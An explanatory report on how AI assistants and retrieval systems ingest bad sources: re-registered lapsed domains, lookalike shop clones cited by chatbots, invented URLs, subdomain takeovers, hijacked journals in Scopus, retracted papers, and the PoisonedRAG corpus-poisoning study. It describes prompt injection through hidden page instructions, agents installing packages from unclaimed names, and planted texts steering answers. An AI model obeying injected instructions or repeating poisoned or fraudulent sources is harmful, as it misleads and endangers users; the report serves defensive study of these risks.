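A search engine can keep listing a site after its domain has expired and before anyone else has registered it. *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* (Antipov, October 2026) reports on "Web Hole", a study of this gap by the security company AIR Security. AIR ran about 2,000 searches of the kind AI assistants make, examined around 6,500 sites, and found 36 unregistered domains still in the search results. Anyone could have bought one and inherited its place in the results without breaking into a server.

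AIR warns that a domain's new holder could publish not only false information but also instructions for AI agents, which are systems that can take actions as well as answer questions. This is called prompt injection. In Claude's case, a language model condenses a fetched page before the agent reads it, but hidden instructions may survive that step and look like part of the reference material. *Web Hole attack targets AI agents via abandoned sites* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives a similar account.

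The potential damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An assistant that only summarises pages might give a distorted answer, while one that can run commands might install malware. AIR described a possible attack and gave no evidence that anyone had used empty domains this way on a large scale.

The 36 domains were about 0.6% of the sites AIR examined. The count includes only domains that were available to register on the day of the check, so it leaves out lapsed domains that someone had already re-registered. Those would be harder to spot because they return a page instead of an error.

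In November 2026, AIR followed up with a larger test of six kinds of attack, including retaken domains. It sent 4,719 programming queries to eight search services that developers use for AI agents and checked more than 282,000 results, according to *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* (Faisal, 2026). Every service returned content already known to be malicious, in 0.8% to 2.2% of searches. Faisal gives no separate figure for retaken domains, so their share is unclear. AIR has not released its queries or scanning software, so other researchers cannot yet repeat the test exactly.

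A related problem affects llms.txt, a file that some websites publish to tell AI agents where to find documentation and software. Researchers checked 6,214 domains belonging to large companies, defence contractors and technology firms, and found 120 whose files pointed to software packages or domains that nobody had registered, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. Some of these names were typing errors rather than lapsed registrations, and a language model may have made up others while writing the documentation. The researchers registered some of the names and uploaded harmless packages that would report back when someone installed them. The first report from inside a Fortune 500 company arrived in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed.

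Large organisations maintained these files to point to resources for their own products, but they still listed names that a stranger could claim. In this experiment, researchers claimed such names, and AI agents installed what they found there.

### How a list might decay

A small calculation shows how lapses could build up in a list that nobody maintains. The rates here are invented for illustration. Take a list of 1,000 domains and assume that 2% of those still in their original hands lapse each year. After five years the number that have lapsed is

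1,000 × (1 − 0.98⁵) ≈ 96.

If strangers re-register a tenth of the roughly 96 lapsed domains, about 10 entries will lead to someone else's site. The other 86 or so will lead nowhere, which is inconvenient but can't put false text into an answer unless someone registers those domains later.

The assumption of a tenth may be too low. EchoLoc found about 782,000 re-registered ".com" and ".net" names in 32 days, or roughly 24,000 a day. According to DropCatch.com, 60,000 to 85,000 names with those endings are released each day. If both figures are about right and fairly stable over time, people eventually re-register 29% to 41% of released names. If people re-registered a third of the list's lapsed names, the list would have about 32 such entries after five years. The share could be higher for listed sources, because a name with good links attracts more bidders than an average one.

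Most of those entries would probably not be malicious by EchoLoc's definition. At EchoLoc's rate of 13.9%, ten retaken domains would include one or two malicious sites, and 32 would include four or five. The rest might be adverts, half-built pages or ordinary businesses, along with any sites that carry on under the old journal's name.

The 2% figure matters just as much, and it will vary from list to list. National newspapers and large publishers rarely lose their main domains. Small societies, finished research projects and annual conferences are much more likely to lose theirs, since the person who paid for the domain may have left. A list that includes many of them for breadth will lose domains faster than one made up of well-known publications.

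## How can a link look right and lead to an impostor?

A spoofed link appears to lead to a trusted source but leads to an impostor. It can work while the real owner still runs the site and keeps its domain registered, whereas an impostor can use a lapsed domain only after the owner has lost it.

Changing one part of a web address can lead to a site run by someone else. Suppose the *Review of Upland Hydrology* is at uplandreview.example and keeps its measurements at data.uplandreview.example/peat. (The ending ".example" is reserved for illustrations, so nobody can register this name.) Everything before the first slash is the host, and the path after it identifies a page. Within the host, "uplandreview.example" is the registrable domain, the part that someone registers. *ClaimMirage* (2026), a study of how language models judge domain names, explains that the registrant can normally create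 subdomains such as "data", but that changing "uplandreview" produces a different registrable domain, which may belong to anyone.

| Where the deception sits | Invented example | Who controls the page | Is the domain on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lookalike name | uplandreview-journal.example | Whoever registered the similar name | No |
| A redirect | uplandreview.example/out, which forwards to another site | The other site's holder | Only at the start |
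| An abandoned subdomain | data.uplandreview.example | Whoever has claimed the service it points to | Yes |
| An outside contribution | bigplatform.example/uplandreview | The user who posted it | Yes |

### Lookalike names

The simplest lookalike is a misspelling of the real name, such as "uplandreveiw.example". Security researchers call this typosquatting. Combosquatting adds a word to the real name, as in "uplandreview-journal.example". An impostor can also keep the name and change the ending, or replace a letter with one from another alphabet, since a Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin "a" in most typefaces. A person copying the address into a list probably won't notice the difference, but software that compares characters will detect it.

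Words added to a real name in a domain may be the hardest trick to spot, because nothing is misspelled and real organisations use such names too. *ClaimMirage* found that claims in a domain name about its own site can also change a language model's judgement of whether the site is a threat. Jungco (2026), in *186 Fake AI Domains Tied to ClickFix, Search Hijacks*, reports that the security company Island found 186 domains imitating AI brands, some of which led to software that hijacks browsers.

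### The Russell & Bromley clones

A British case from June 2026 shows how lookalikes can get into an AI system's answers. Russell & Bromley, a footwear and handbag retailer, went into administration on 21 January 2026, and the clothing chain Next bought the brand. The original business stopped trading and no longer had its own official website, but shoppers kept searching for the name.

Fraudsters filled the gap with copies of the shop's website. *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, a statement by the British consumer protection body National Trading Standards and the scam-checking service Ask Silver, lists some of their domains. Most added words to the brand name, as in "russellandbromleylondon" and "russellbromleyonlineuk", while "russell-and-bromley" only added hyphens. The sites offered discounts of up to 80%, took payment and delivered nothing.

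Ask Silver asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags. According to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026), the answer suggested products with prices and linked to its sources, some of which were the clones. According to Ask Silver's data, AI recommendations sent hundreds of visitors a day to such sites, but the joint statement doesn't explain how they were counted.

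OpenAI said it had removed the fraudulent sites from its search index, and Next said it was trying to have them taken down. Removing known clones does not stop someone from registering another similar name. The trade publication The Industry found one more clone promoted through ChatGPT, according to ftw.pi.tv's *Fake Sites Infiltrate ChatGPT, Brands Move to Lock Down Product Data*.

Retrieval is a more likely cause of the problem than the "poisoning" that National Trading Standards blamed, by which it meant malicious documents in a model's training data. ChatGPT linked to the clones as sources, and OpenAI responded by removing them from a search index, which would not change what a model had learned in training. TechSpot reports that Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested scammers were taking advantage of the missing official site. Its absence probably helped them, but it can't have been essential,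 because Ask Silver also found clones of Dunelm, a home furnishings retailer that still has its own site.

An allowlist of domains made before the collapse would have excluded all the clones. Someone who adds the brand to a list afterwards is at greater risk, because a search might turn up a clone and there would be no official site to compare it with.

### How often chatbots show the wrong shop

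Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, tested how common such results are. In September 2026, it put five shopping questions about 151 brands to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity and collected 6,795 answers. Podqi examined the cited sites' DNS records, redirects, certificates and prices, according to Clubic's *Chatbots IA*. About 9% of the answers included a site that Podqi considered risky. The share was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini.

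These rates include more than fraud. Podqi classed 718 of the 4,437 domains it checked as risky, but only 351 of those were suspected fakes, according to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026). The other 367 were dead domains that someone might register later. An answer also counted if it mentioned a risky site to warn about it. Landymore's *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (2026) reports that 57% of the answers with a risky site recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment and 9% warned against it.

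Questions about a brand's regional websites led to risky sites most often, in 16% of answers. About 40 of the brands had no regional shops, so the correct answer was that there weren't any. Among the risky sites in these answers, 36% had a country-code ending or a place name in their domain. This matters for international source lists because a real publication's national edition often has the same kind of address as a fake.

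Podqi sells brand protection, and one of the tested brands is a client. It also chose the questions and the brands, including streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy, and it used different AI models to classify sites in the two rounds of the test. An earlier test gives its results some support. Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026) summarises that test, which the firm Searchable published in July 2026 and which used more than 72,000 questions about British retailers. About one in 15 answers that contained web addresses pointed to a dead link, a copy or a different business. Perplexity again had the highest rate, at 10%, but Gemini (5%) did slightly worse than ChatGPT (4%), so the order of those two probably depends on the questions.

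### Addresses that models make up

A model can also make up a wrong address that sounds right. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a 2025 test in which the security company asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 brands' sites. The questions were ones a user might ask after losing a bookmark. The answers contained 97 different domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses.

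Netcraft's figures are shares of distinct domains, not of answers, so they don't support its conclusion that more than one user in three could end up at a site the brand doesn't own. If a model gave a bank's real address 99 times and an invented one once, half of the distinct domains it gave would be wrong, but only 1% of its answers would be.

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran a much larger study, *Phantom Squatting* (June 2026). It used 685,339 prompts covering 913 brands, and two small, cheap models from 2025 responded with 2.1 million distinct addresses. About 37% did not exist, and threat databases flagged 0.61% as malicious. The researchers designed the prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise, so both figures are probably higher than in normal use.

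Strangers could not register most of the invented addresses, because half had a made-up path on a real domain and another 39.5% had a made-up subdomain of a real domain. The remaining 10.8%, about 87,630 addresses, had a made-up registrable domain. Unit 42 also reports finding about 250,000 unregistered domains, which is hard to reconcile with that breakdown.

Some of the domain names that the models invented were later registered. On 8 March 2026 the models produced addresses on a domain resembling that of a national postal service's online marketplace. Someone registered the domain on 31 March and used it to steal payment details. Unit 42 found a few similar cases, with gaps of up to 51 days. These cases don't prove that criminals get their ideas from chatbots, because someone imitating a postal service may well think of the same obvious name. In another case, a fraudster had registered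 a fake bank domain 11 months before the models produced it. Wherever the fraudster gets the name, an address that a chatbot invented may lead nowhere when a list keeper adds it and lead to a working impostor a month later.

The models in both studies are now old. The closest evidence on newer ones is about software packages. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five frontier models and found 104 nonexistent package names that all five had invented. Newer models may be better at rejecting an impostor that a search returns. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes a test in which researchers added a fabricated company to simulated search results alongside five real ones. Six of nine models recommended it in at least 94% of runs, but the newest, Claude Fable 5, consistently left it out and explained why. Searching before answering should also reduce invented addresses, though Podqi's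 results show that live search produces errors too.

### Comparing an address with a list

An allowlist can exclude every lookalike, but only if the software compares addresses correctly. A careless developer might accept any address that contains the text of a list entry. If the entry is "uplandreview.example", all five of these addresses would pass:

| Address | Registrable domain | Correct decision |
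|---|---|---|
| uplandreview.example/peat | uplandreview.example | Accept |
| data.uplandreview.example/peat | uplandreview.example | Accept |
| uplandreview.example.mirror.test/peat | mirror.test | Reject |
| mirror.test/uplandreview.example | mirror.test | Reject |
| olduplandreview.example/peat | olduplandreview.example | Reject |

Whoever owns mirror.test can put any words before that domain or after the slash, including the journal's full address. Checking only whether the host ends with the entry would reject both mirror.test addresses, but it would still accept "olduplandreview.example", which a stranger could register.

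The software should first separate the host from the rest of the address, using a standard parser, and put it in lower case. It should then accept a host *h* for an entry *e* only if

*h* = *e*, or *h* ends with "." + *e*.

With the added dot, "data.uplandreview.example" matches because it ends with ".uplandreview.example", but "olduplandreview.example" does not match. When the entry is a registrable domain, this rule gives the same result as finding the registrable domain of each address and comparing the two.

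Taking the last two parts of the host gives the registrable domain for most ".com" addresses, but it would reduce every address ending in ".co.uk" to "co.uk". Software therefore relies on the Public Suffix List, a shared file of the endings under which different people can register names. An allowlist should not include any of these endings as an entry by itself, because that entry would cover thousands of unrelated sites.

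### Why the final address matters

Even a correct comparison fails if the software makes it too early. A web server can answer a request with a redirect, an instruction to fetch a different address instead. Journals use redirects for good reasons, for example when they move to a new publisher. But some sites also have a page that forwards visitors to whatever address the link contains, often to count clicks. If the *Review* had one, anyone could write the link

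uplandreview.example/out?to=mirror.test

The link passes because its host is on the list. The software then follows the redirect and gives the model the text from mirror.test. If the system cites only the starting address, the answer will credit the journal with text it never published.

The system therefore has to compare the final address with the list, because the text comes from that address. Preferably, it should check each redirect before following it, so that it never contacts an unlisted server. This will sometimes block a source that has legitimately moved until the keeper approves the new address, but the delay is reasonable because a move is a good time to review the entry.

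This problem is common in lists of academic sources. Papers often have a permanent link at doi.org, which redirects to the publisher's site. If a list includes doi.org and the software checks only the starting address, it will accept any site that a doi.org link leads to. If the software checks the final address, the list needs to include the publishers' own domains.

Even with this check, the system can correctly record which page it read while a reader who clicks the citation ends up somewhere else. Unit 42 notes that some attackers show harmless content to automated visitors and redirect only people.

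### Abandoned subdomains

An abandoned subdomain passes both checks because the final address belongs to the listed domain. Suppose the society rents a cloud service to host its measurements and adds a DNS record that points data.uplandreview.example to it. Years later it cancels the service but forgets to delete the record. If the cloud company lets customers choose names, a stranger can open an account, claim the name the society gave up and publish under the society's subdomain. The stranger can usually get a valid certificate for it too. The society's main site keeps working, so people there have little reason to notice.

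*Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues, 2024) provided the first evidence that attackers were doing this in practice. Starting in 2020, the researchers spent three years monitoring domains and subdomains that pointed to cloud services and belonged to companies, governments, universities and popular websites. The number they monitored grew from 1.5 million to 3.1 million. Owners change their own sites all the time, so a change in content alone was weak evidence of an attack. The researchers therefore grouped similar changes that occurred at many sites within a short period, inspected them by hand and derived signatures to find more.

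They found 20,904 hijacks, equal to about 0.7% of the final collection. A third lasted more than 65 days. Attackers had taken over addresses at 31% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and one organisation lost control of more than 100 subdomains. The figures cover the years up to 2023 and may not match today's rate. They are also probably too low for that period, because the method could find only hijacks that resembled others.

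About 75% of the abuse aimed to manipulate search rankings. Attackers preferred domains with an established reputation and often put thousands of pages behind an "under maintenance" front page. An AI system that searches the web could use the resulting rankings. An allowlist offers little protection, because an entry for a domain usually covers its subdomains. A keeper who needs only the journal's articles can reduce the risk by listing the exact host that serves them, if the search tool supports such an entry.

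### Other people's pages on a trusted domain

Many large sites let members of the public publish under the site's own domain. Nobody has to lose control of anything for an impostor to appear there. Netcraft found an example when it asked Perplexity for the login page of the American bank Wells Fargo. The top link was a fake login page on sites.google.com, where anyone can build a free website. The domain belonged to Google, as it appeared to, but the page belonged to a fraudster. Netcraft has also found more than 17,000 AI-written phishing pages on GitBook, a service for publishing software manuals. (A hacked site has a similar effect, except that its owner never agreed to host strangers' pages.)

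Sites like these need more specific rules than a domain match. If each user has a subdomain, as on github.io, the list should name the whole host, so that approving "alice.github.io" does not also approve "bob.github.io". The Public Suffix List includes many shared endings like github.io, which lets software treat each user's site as separate. On sites.google.com and the code-sharing site GitHub, all users share one host and only the path differs. The entry must then include the account, and the software must compare whole segments of the path, or "/upland" will also match "/upland-news".

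The account name also has to be right. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) tested six models on GitHub projects and found that they often supplied the wrong account. In 34% to 64% of cases, the account existed but was unconnected to the project. A rule that allowed all of GitHub would let all of those mistakes through. If a tool can't match paths, as with Anthropic's page-fetching tool, a developer who wants to allow only one GitHub account has to enforce that restriction in separate software.

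A rule based on web addresses cannot separate an article from the comments below it, because both share the same address. According to Inside Retail's *ChatGPT is reportedly sending shoppers to scam sites*, the security company Eset says that scammers plant false telephone numbers and links in forum posts and press releases, which AI tools then repeat as fact. A list's keeper may be right to approve an address and the fetched page may still contain a scammer's reply a few lines below an expert's careful answer.

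## How do indexes admit bad sources by their own error?

Some index entries are wrong because the index's maintainers made a mistake, such as storing an impostor's papers under a real journal's name. Scholarly indexes are the best-documented case, since researchers have recorded hundreds of attempts to impersonate the journals they list. These errors differ from a scammer posting below an expert's answer, which exploits a correct entry.

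### How journal hijacking works

A hijacked journal is a fraudulent site that poses as a real journal by using its title, ISSN and other identifying data. Its operators charge researchers a fee to publish. They usually skip peer review and accept papers on almost any subject, because every paper brings in money.

Abalkina's *Journal hijacking* describes two ways to hijack a journal. Some hijackers build a new website for an existing journal. This works best when the journal appears only in print, because the fake site is then the only one anyone can find. Other hijackers register a journal's domain after it lapses and inherit the trust it still has.

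The customers of hijacked journals are researchers whose careers depend on publishing in indexed journals. *How hijacked journals keep fooling one of the world's leading databases* (Abalkina, 2021) describes a clone of the *Annals of the Romanian Society for Cell Biology*, a print journal that Scopus had covered since 2009. The clone's domain was registered in October 2020. It charged about $200 a paper and published more than 5,000 papers in the first five months of 2021, so it could have taken in about $1 million.

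Getting into an index helps the hijackers sell publication to authors. A paper that appears in Scopus counts towards its author's record, whoever published it. A cautious author may also look up the journal's homepage in the index to check that the site is genuine, but this doesn't protect them if the index links to the clone.

### Sixty-seven journals in Scopus

The most systematic count comes from *Challenges posed by hijacked journals in Scopus*, in which Abalkina (2024) checked Scopus for 321 hijacked journals that other analysts had identified in three lists. A *Science* news story explains the method, and Heins (2023) reposted it in *Leading scholarly database listed hundreds of papers from ‘hijacked’ journals*.

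At least 67 hijacked journals had got into Scopus since 2013. Scopus had indexed unauthorised papers from the hijackers under the names of 44 journals, and the homepage links in 34 journals' profiles led to the hijackers' sites. Eleven journals had both problems.

About a fifth of the known hijacked journals, 67 in all, reached Scopus. Hijackers pick journals that Scopus already covers, so this share does not measure a random fake's chance of getting in. The count is a minimum because it could include only hijackings that someone had already listed. Abalkina could not work out which method the hijackers had used for half of the 67.

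Scopus covers more than 27,000 active journals, according to The Publication Plan's *Hijacked journals* (2024), so the 67 hijacked journals are about 0.25% of the total. But they accounted for a far larger share of some countries' papers. Abalkina calculated that they supplied 41.5% of the papers from Uzbekistan that Scopus had indexed in 2021 by mid-May, 8.4% of those from Iraq and 1.5% of those from India. An AI system that used Scopus to summarise recent Uzbek research would have drawn on a much worse sample than the overall figure suggests.

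### The *Russian Law Journal*

Web of Science, a rival database owned by the company Clarivate, has also indexed papers that probably came from hijackers. Abalkina, in *Three journals’ web domains expired. Then major indexes pointed to hijacked versions*, follows the *Russian Law Journal* through these steps:

- In 2021, the real journal stopped publishing.
- At the end of 2022, its domain expired.
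- By January 2023, an imitation of the journal was running on that domain.
- In May 2023, Clarivate's public catalogue of journals still linked to the domain, and Web of Science held 59 papers from the journal indexed in 2022 and 2023.

Abalkina concludes that all 59 papers may have come from the hijackers, because the real journal had already closed. This is likely for most of them but not certain. The domain did not expire until the end of 2022, so any papers indexed earlier that year must have come from somewhere else, perhaps as late entries from the real journal.

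The address in Clarivate's link stayed the same throughout, so nobody had to trick Clarivate into changing it, and a check for altered entries would have found nothing. The papers were a better clue, because the clone accepted hundreds from different disciplines under the name of a law journal.

The domain of the *Journal of Academic Leadership* was on sale for $3,000 in December 2021, and someone had bought it by March 2022. It now hosts a fake version of the journal, and Scopus linked to it for a time. If the buyer charged $200 a paper, as the *Annals* clone did, 15 papers would be enough to recover the price.

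### Where the checks failed

Some failures happen when a journal first applies. Scopus admitted *Science of Law* in July 2024, according to *Scopus indexed a journal with a fake editorial board*, an article on Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn and fraudulent research. The journal listed three editors at American universities, but the universities' directories did not include them. After Retraction Watch asked about the journal, Elsevier said it would remove it. Looking up the editors would have helped, but comparing the journal with a genuine version would not have, because it had not stolen another journal's identity.

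An index can also list the wrong website for a journal it was right to admit. In some cases, hijackers got Scopus to list an address other than the real journal's. Scopus linked the *Annals* to its clone even though the international ISSN register described the journal as print-only. When a website suddenly appears for a print-only journal, the index should ask the publisher about it, especially if the domain is only a few months old.

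The people who run an index also need to know who is sending them papers, because anyone can copy the title and ISSN that identify a journal. By mid-May 2021, Scopus had indexed nearly 3,200 papers from the *Annals* for that year alone, compared with fewer than 100 in each of the previous five years. The discovery of the fraud began with a paper in this cell biology journal about the Soviet resistance to Germany's 1941 invasion. Officials at the previous publisher, a Romanian university, confirmed to Abalkina that it no longer produced the journal.

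A former manager at Web of Science commented below Abalkina's article that Scopus kept falling for such clones partly because its selection process involved less human work. This may be part of the explanation, but the *Russian Law Journal* got past Web of Science's own editors.

An index can admit a clone of a journal when it does not notice that the real one has closed. The real *Hong Kong Journal of Social Sciences* published only in Chinese and apparently ended in 2022 with volume 58. Scopus then indexed an issue 59 from an English-language clone that had been running since 2019. Retraction Watch estimated that more than 55 of the clone's papers were in the database. Closed journals appeal to hijackers because no editor is left to complain, and the clone may be the only site still using the name.

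An index that removes a hijacker's papers may later admit more of them. *Linguistica Antverpiensia*, a translation studies journal in Antwerp, lengthened its title and moved to a new domain. In 2021, hijackers registered the old domain, which matched the shorter title, according to Retraction Watch. Scopus then listed the cloned journal's address and some of its papers. The real journal's chief editor, Isabelle Robert, told *Science* that Scopus was slow to correct this and later indexed more papers from the clone.

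Something similar happened to the *Transylvanian Review*. Al-Amr (2020), in *How did content from a hijacked journal end up*, describes reporting fake papers to Scopus in October 2019. A support worker asked the selection board to reassess the journal's quality and said Scopus would drop the journal if the board found it poor. The problem was that someone was impersonating the journal, not the journal's quality, so dropping it would have punished the victim.

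Scopus eventually removed 112 articles dated 2018 to 2020, but the route by which they got in was still open, and Al-Amr found a new fake one in the database a few days later. Scopus deleted that too. In a comment on the article, someone from Elsevier said that an audit of the older papers had found 13 more to remove.

### When one index relies on another

These errors spread because people who compile other lists treat inclusion in an index as evidence that a journal is legitimate. Universities and government agencies use Scopus to draw up their own lists of journals where researchers should publish. The World Health Organization's library of COVID-19 research took papers from Scopus, Web of Science and other databases that people normally trust. Abalkina found hundreds of papers from hijacked journals among the library's more than 318,000 entries, Retraction Watch reported.

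Several of the 67 journals were also on Finland's national journal list, according to Publication Forum's *Hijacked journals as a nuisance to the scientific community* (2024), which reports that staff would review their entries that spring, paying particular attention to links. Researchers rely on these links to avoid fakes. University of Turku's *The pitfalls of publishing* recommends Publication Forum's portal as a reliable way to reach genuine journals, which is good advice as long as Publication Forum's staff check the addresses independently.

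A journal's listing in a second index is stronger evidence that the journal is safe to use if the two indexes checked it separately. Suppose each index wrongly lists 1% of the journals it considers. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about a given journal one time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). If one copies the other, both will be wrong one time in 100, and the second listing adds no evidence.

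Scopus's board considers citations, among other things, when it assesses a journal, so citations to a hijacker's papers can help make the journal look established. Papers in *PLoS One* and other legitimate journals have cited work from the *Annals* clone.

### Elsevier removes the links

When Abalkina's study came out, Elsevier told *Science* that it had started "a thorough investigation" of the journals, their links and their papers. It had already removed 13 homepage links and said it was using software, researchers' reports and its advisory board to find suspicious titles. In December 2023 it deleted the homepage links of every journal in Scopus.

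With its homepage links removed, Scopus can no longer send an author or a program to a clone's homepage. The 23 journals whose only problem was a bad link needed no other correction in Scopus. But genuine journals lost their links too, so authors lost a quick way to find the real site. Thomas Jefferson University's *Scopus Addresses Hijacked Journal Sites* tells authors to follow the publisher links on individual articles instead. These links use permanent identifiers (DOIs) from doi.org, although hijackers sometimes register their own DOIs.

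Removing the links did not remove the papers. In 2024, Abalkina reported new evidence that hijackers were still getting papers into Scopus. According to Abalkina, the number of affected journals from the study fell from 41 in September 2023 to nine in May 2024. Deleting the links must have caused some of that fall, because any journal with only a bad link would have dropped out of the count. The figures therefore do not show how thoroughly Elsevier removed the papers.

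Elsevier does not document its deletions, so it is also hard to tell which papers it has removed. In a 2022 interview published by Freie Universität Berlin, Abalkina said that Scopus does not notify users when someone has hijacked a journal. A company that copied Scopus records into its own search tool could therefore keep a fake paper for years after Scopus had deleted it.

Elsevier's own AI features answer from the records stored in Scopus, so they depend much more on the papers than on the homepage links. According to the company's *Scopus AI*, Elsevier has taken extensive steps to exclude retracted articles. That filter would probably miss most hijacked papers, because a retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper it published, and the real journal never published the clone's papers. Elsevier's support page, *Scopus AI-Enabled Features (Scopus AI, Semantic Search, AI Query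 Builder)*, lists relevance, recency and citation count among the factors used to rank sources. A new clone's papers would benefit from being recent, although their lack of citations would lower their ranking.

### The Hijacked Journal Checker

Abalkina and Retraction Watch have run a public list of hijacked journals, the Hijacked Journal Checker, since May 2022. It began with slightly more than 100 entries and had 236 by December 2023 and more than 350 by May 2025. By 3 January 2026 it had more than 400 (Retraction Watch, 2026).

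Abalkina puts the growth at 70 to 80 new hijacked journals a year. The total does not show how many are active at any one time, because the list keeps closed sites. These entries are worth keeping because hijackers often abandon an address once someone exposes it, and the old entry can help explain a strange citation years later.

Hijackers used to avoid the big publishers, whose lawyers and familiar website designs made a clone harder to sustain. But in 2024, someone cloned 13 journals from Elsevier, Springer and other publishers, with pages identical to the originals except for a slightly different domain. More recently, hijackers cloned Elsevier's *Journal of Informetrics*, a leading journal on measuring research. Abalkina told the publisher, but the fake site was still running when Retraction Watch interviewed her about the list's 400th entry.

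### Do AI tools cite hijacked journals?

No published test appears to have measured how often AI research tools retrieve papers from hijacked journals. The closest evidence is about visits to the fake sites. Pallás, Dadkhah and Dávid (2026), in *Hijacked medical journals and the risk to scholarly integrity*, looked up 380 known hijacked journals in Semrush, a service that estimates web traffic. More than half were still active, and AI tools, email and search engines were among the main channels that brought visitors to them.

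This suggests that chatbots give people links to hijacked journals. It does not show that the chatbots use the journals' papers to answer science questions, because many of the visitors may have been authors looking for somewhere to publish.

Chatbots also seem poor at recognising the fakes. *Benchmarking AI chatbots* (Hegedűs, Dadkhah and Dávid, 2025) tested seven chatbots on 31 hijacked medical journals and the genuine versions. The chatbots could explain what a hijacked journal was but could not reliably identify either the fake journals or the real ones. Copilot did best but still made mistakes. The test is more than a year and a half old, and newer models may do better.

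### Retracted papers in AI research tools

Researchers have tested AI tools much more thoroughly on retracted papers. The error is different there, because the paper did appear in the journal and the index was right to list it at the time, but the paper's listed status later went out of date.

MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a June 2025 test of four research tools, with questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five, and none mentioned the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, and in a repeat test in August it cited only five of the papers. The drop is good evidence that missing retraction data caused much of the problem, though other parts of the tool may also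 have changed over the summer.

In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025, using the ten most cited retracted papers and five recent retractions. For each paper, they asked for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. The table shows how many papers each tool handled correctly on all five questions, and how many it included in its overview or list without a warning.

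| Tool | All five answers correct (of 15) | Included without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools built for research did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of them rely on fixed databases that are not regularly updated with new retractions, whereas general chatbots search more widely. If so, relying on a curated collection was a disadvantage because the collection was out of date. The sample is small, though, and the version of Consensus tested dated from July, so the result may not reflect its new retraction data.

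A tool can get a low number in the last column by failing to find retracted papers, so a low number is not always a good sign. The same problem affects the results of *AI misuse of retracted literature*, which tested three chatbots with questions based on 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT relied on retracted papers in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53, and DeepSeek in one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind each question, so DeepSeek may have used fewer retracted papers because it found fewer.

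A model's memory cannot replace missing retraction data. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without web access on the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. They made the opposite mistake only 28 times among 34,070 sound articles.

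The training data may be part of the reason. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimated that about a third of 38,422 retracted papers were in peS2o, a collection of research papers for training models. For 79% of a sample of those found, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

Yet information about retractions is often easy to get. In a separate sample of 400 papers retracted at least two years earlier, the free research catalogue OpenAlex had records for 397 and marked 392 of them as retracted. Very recent retractions may take longer to appear, and publishers label them inconsistently. Readers can also bypass an index by uploading an old PDF of a retracted paper to an AI system, as Tay points out in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*.

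Hijacked papers are likely to be harder to screen out than retracted ones, because they usually have no retraction notice for a tool to look up. But they may turn up less often than the famous retracted papers in these tests, since few researchers cite them. Some of what they report is also true. In one study that Abalkina cites, 66% of sampled papers from hijacked journals contained plagiarism, so an AI system that retrieves one may credit a correct finding to the wrong people.

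## How much can one bad source change an answer?

A bad document can change an answer only if the system retrieves it and the model then relies on it. A fake paper that ranks fortieth does no harm, and neither does one that the model reads and rejects. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. For a given question, the chance that the document causes a wrong answer is a product:

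P(wrong answer) = P(retrieved) × P(relied on, once retrieved)

Suppose the new owner of the *Review of Upland Hydrology*'s domain posts an article falsely claiming that restored peat bogs make floods worse. If a system retrieves the article for 40% of questions about peat and floods, and the model repeats its claim as fact half the time, the article makes 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of those answers wrong. Halving either probability would halve that share. The overall harm also depends on how often users ask about the topic. If a fifth of the questions to a flood agency's assistant are about peat and floods, the article makes 4% of all its answers wrong. For a general chatbot, where perhaps one question in 10,000 is on the topic, it makes one answer in 50,000 wrong.

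Zou and colleagues also tested texts that met only one condition. When the system nearly always retrieved the texts but they did not contain the chosen wrong answer, it gave that answer for 3% of questions. When it never retrieved the texts, it gave that answer for 2%, probably by coincidence.

### PoisonedRAG and its successors

*PoisonedRAG* is the usual starting point for research on corpus poisoning, which means placing false or manipulative documents where a retrieval system will find them. Zou and colleagues used three collections of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. For each of 100 questions per collection, they picked a wrong answer and planted five texts supporting it. With Google's PaLM 2 model, the system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively. Across eight models, the rate was between 88% and 99%.

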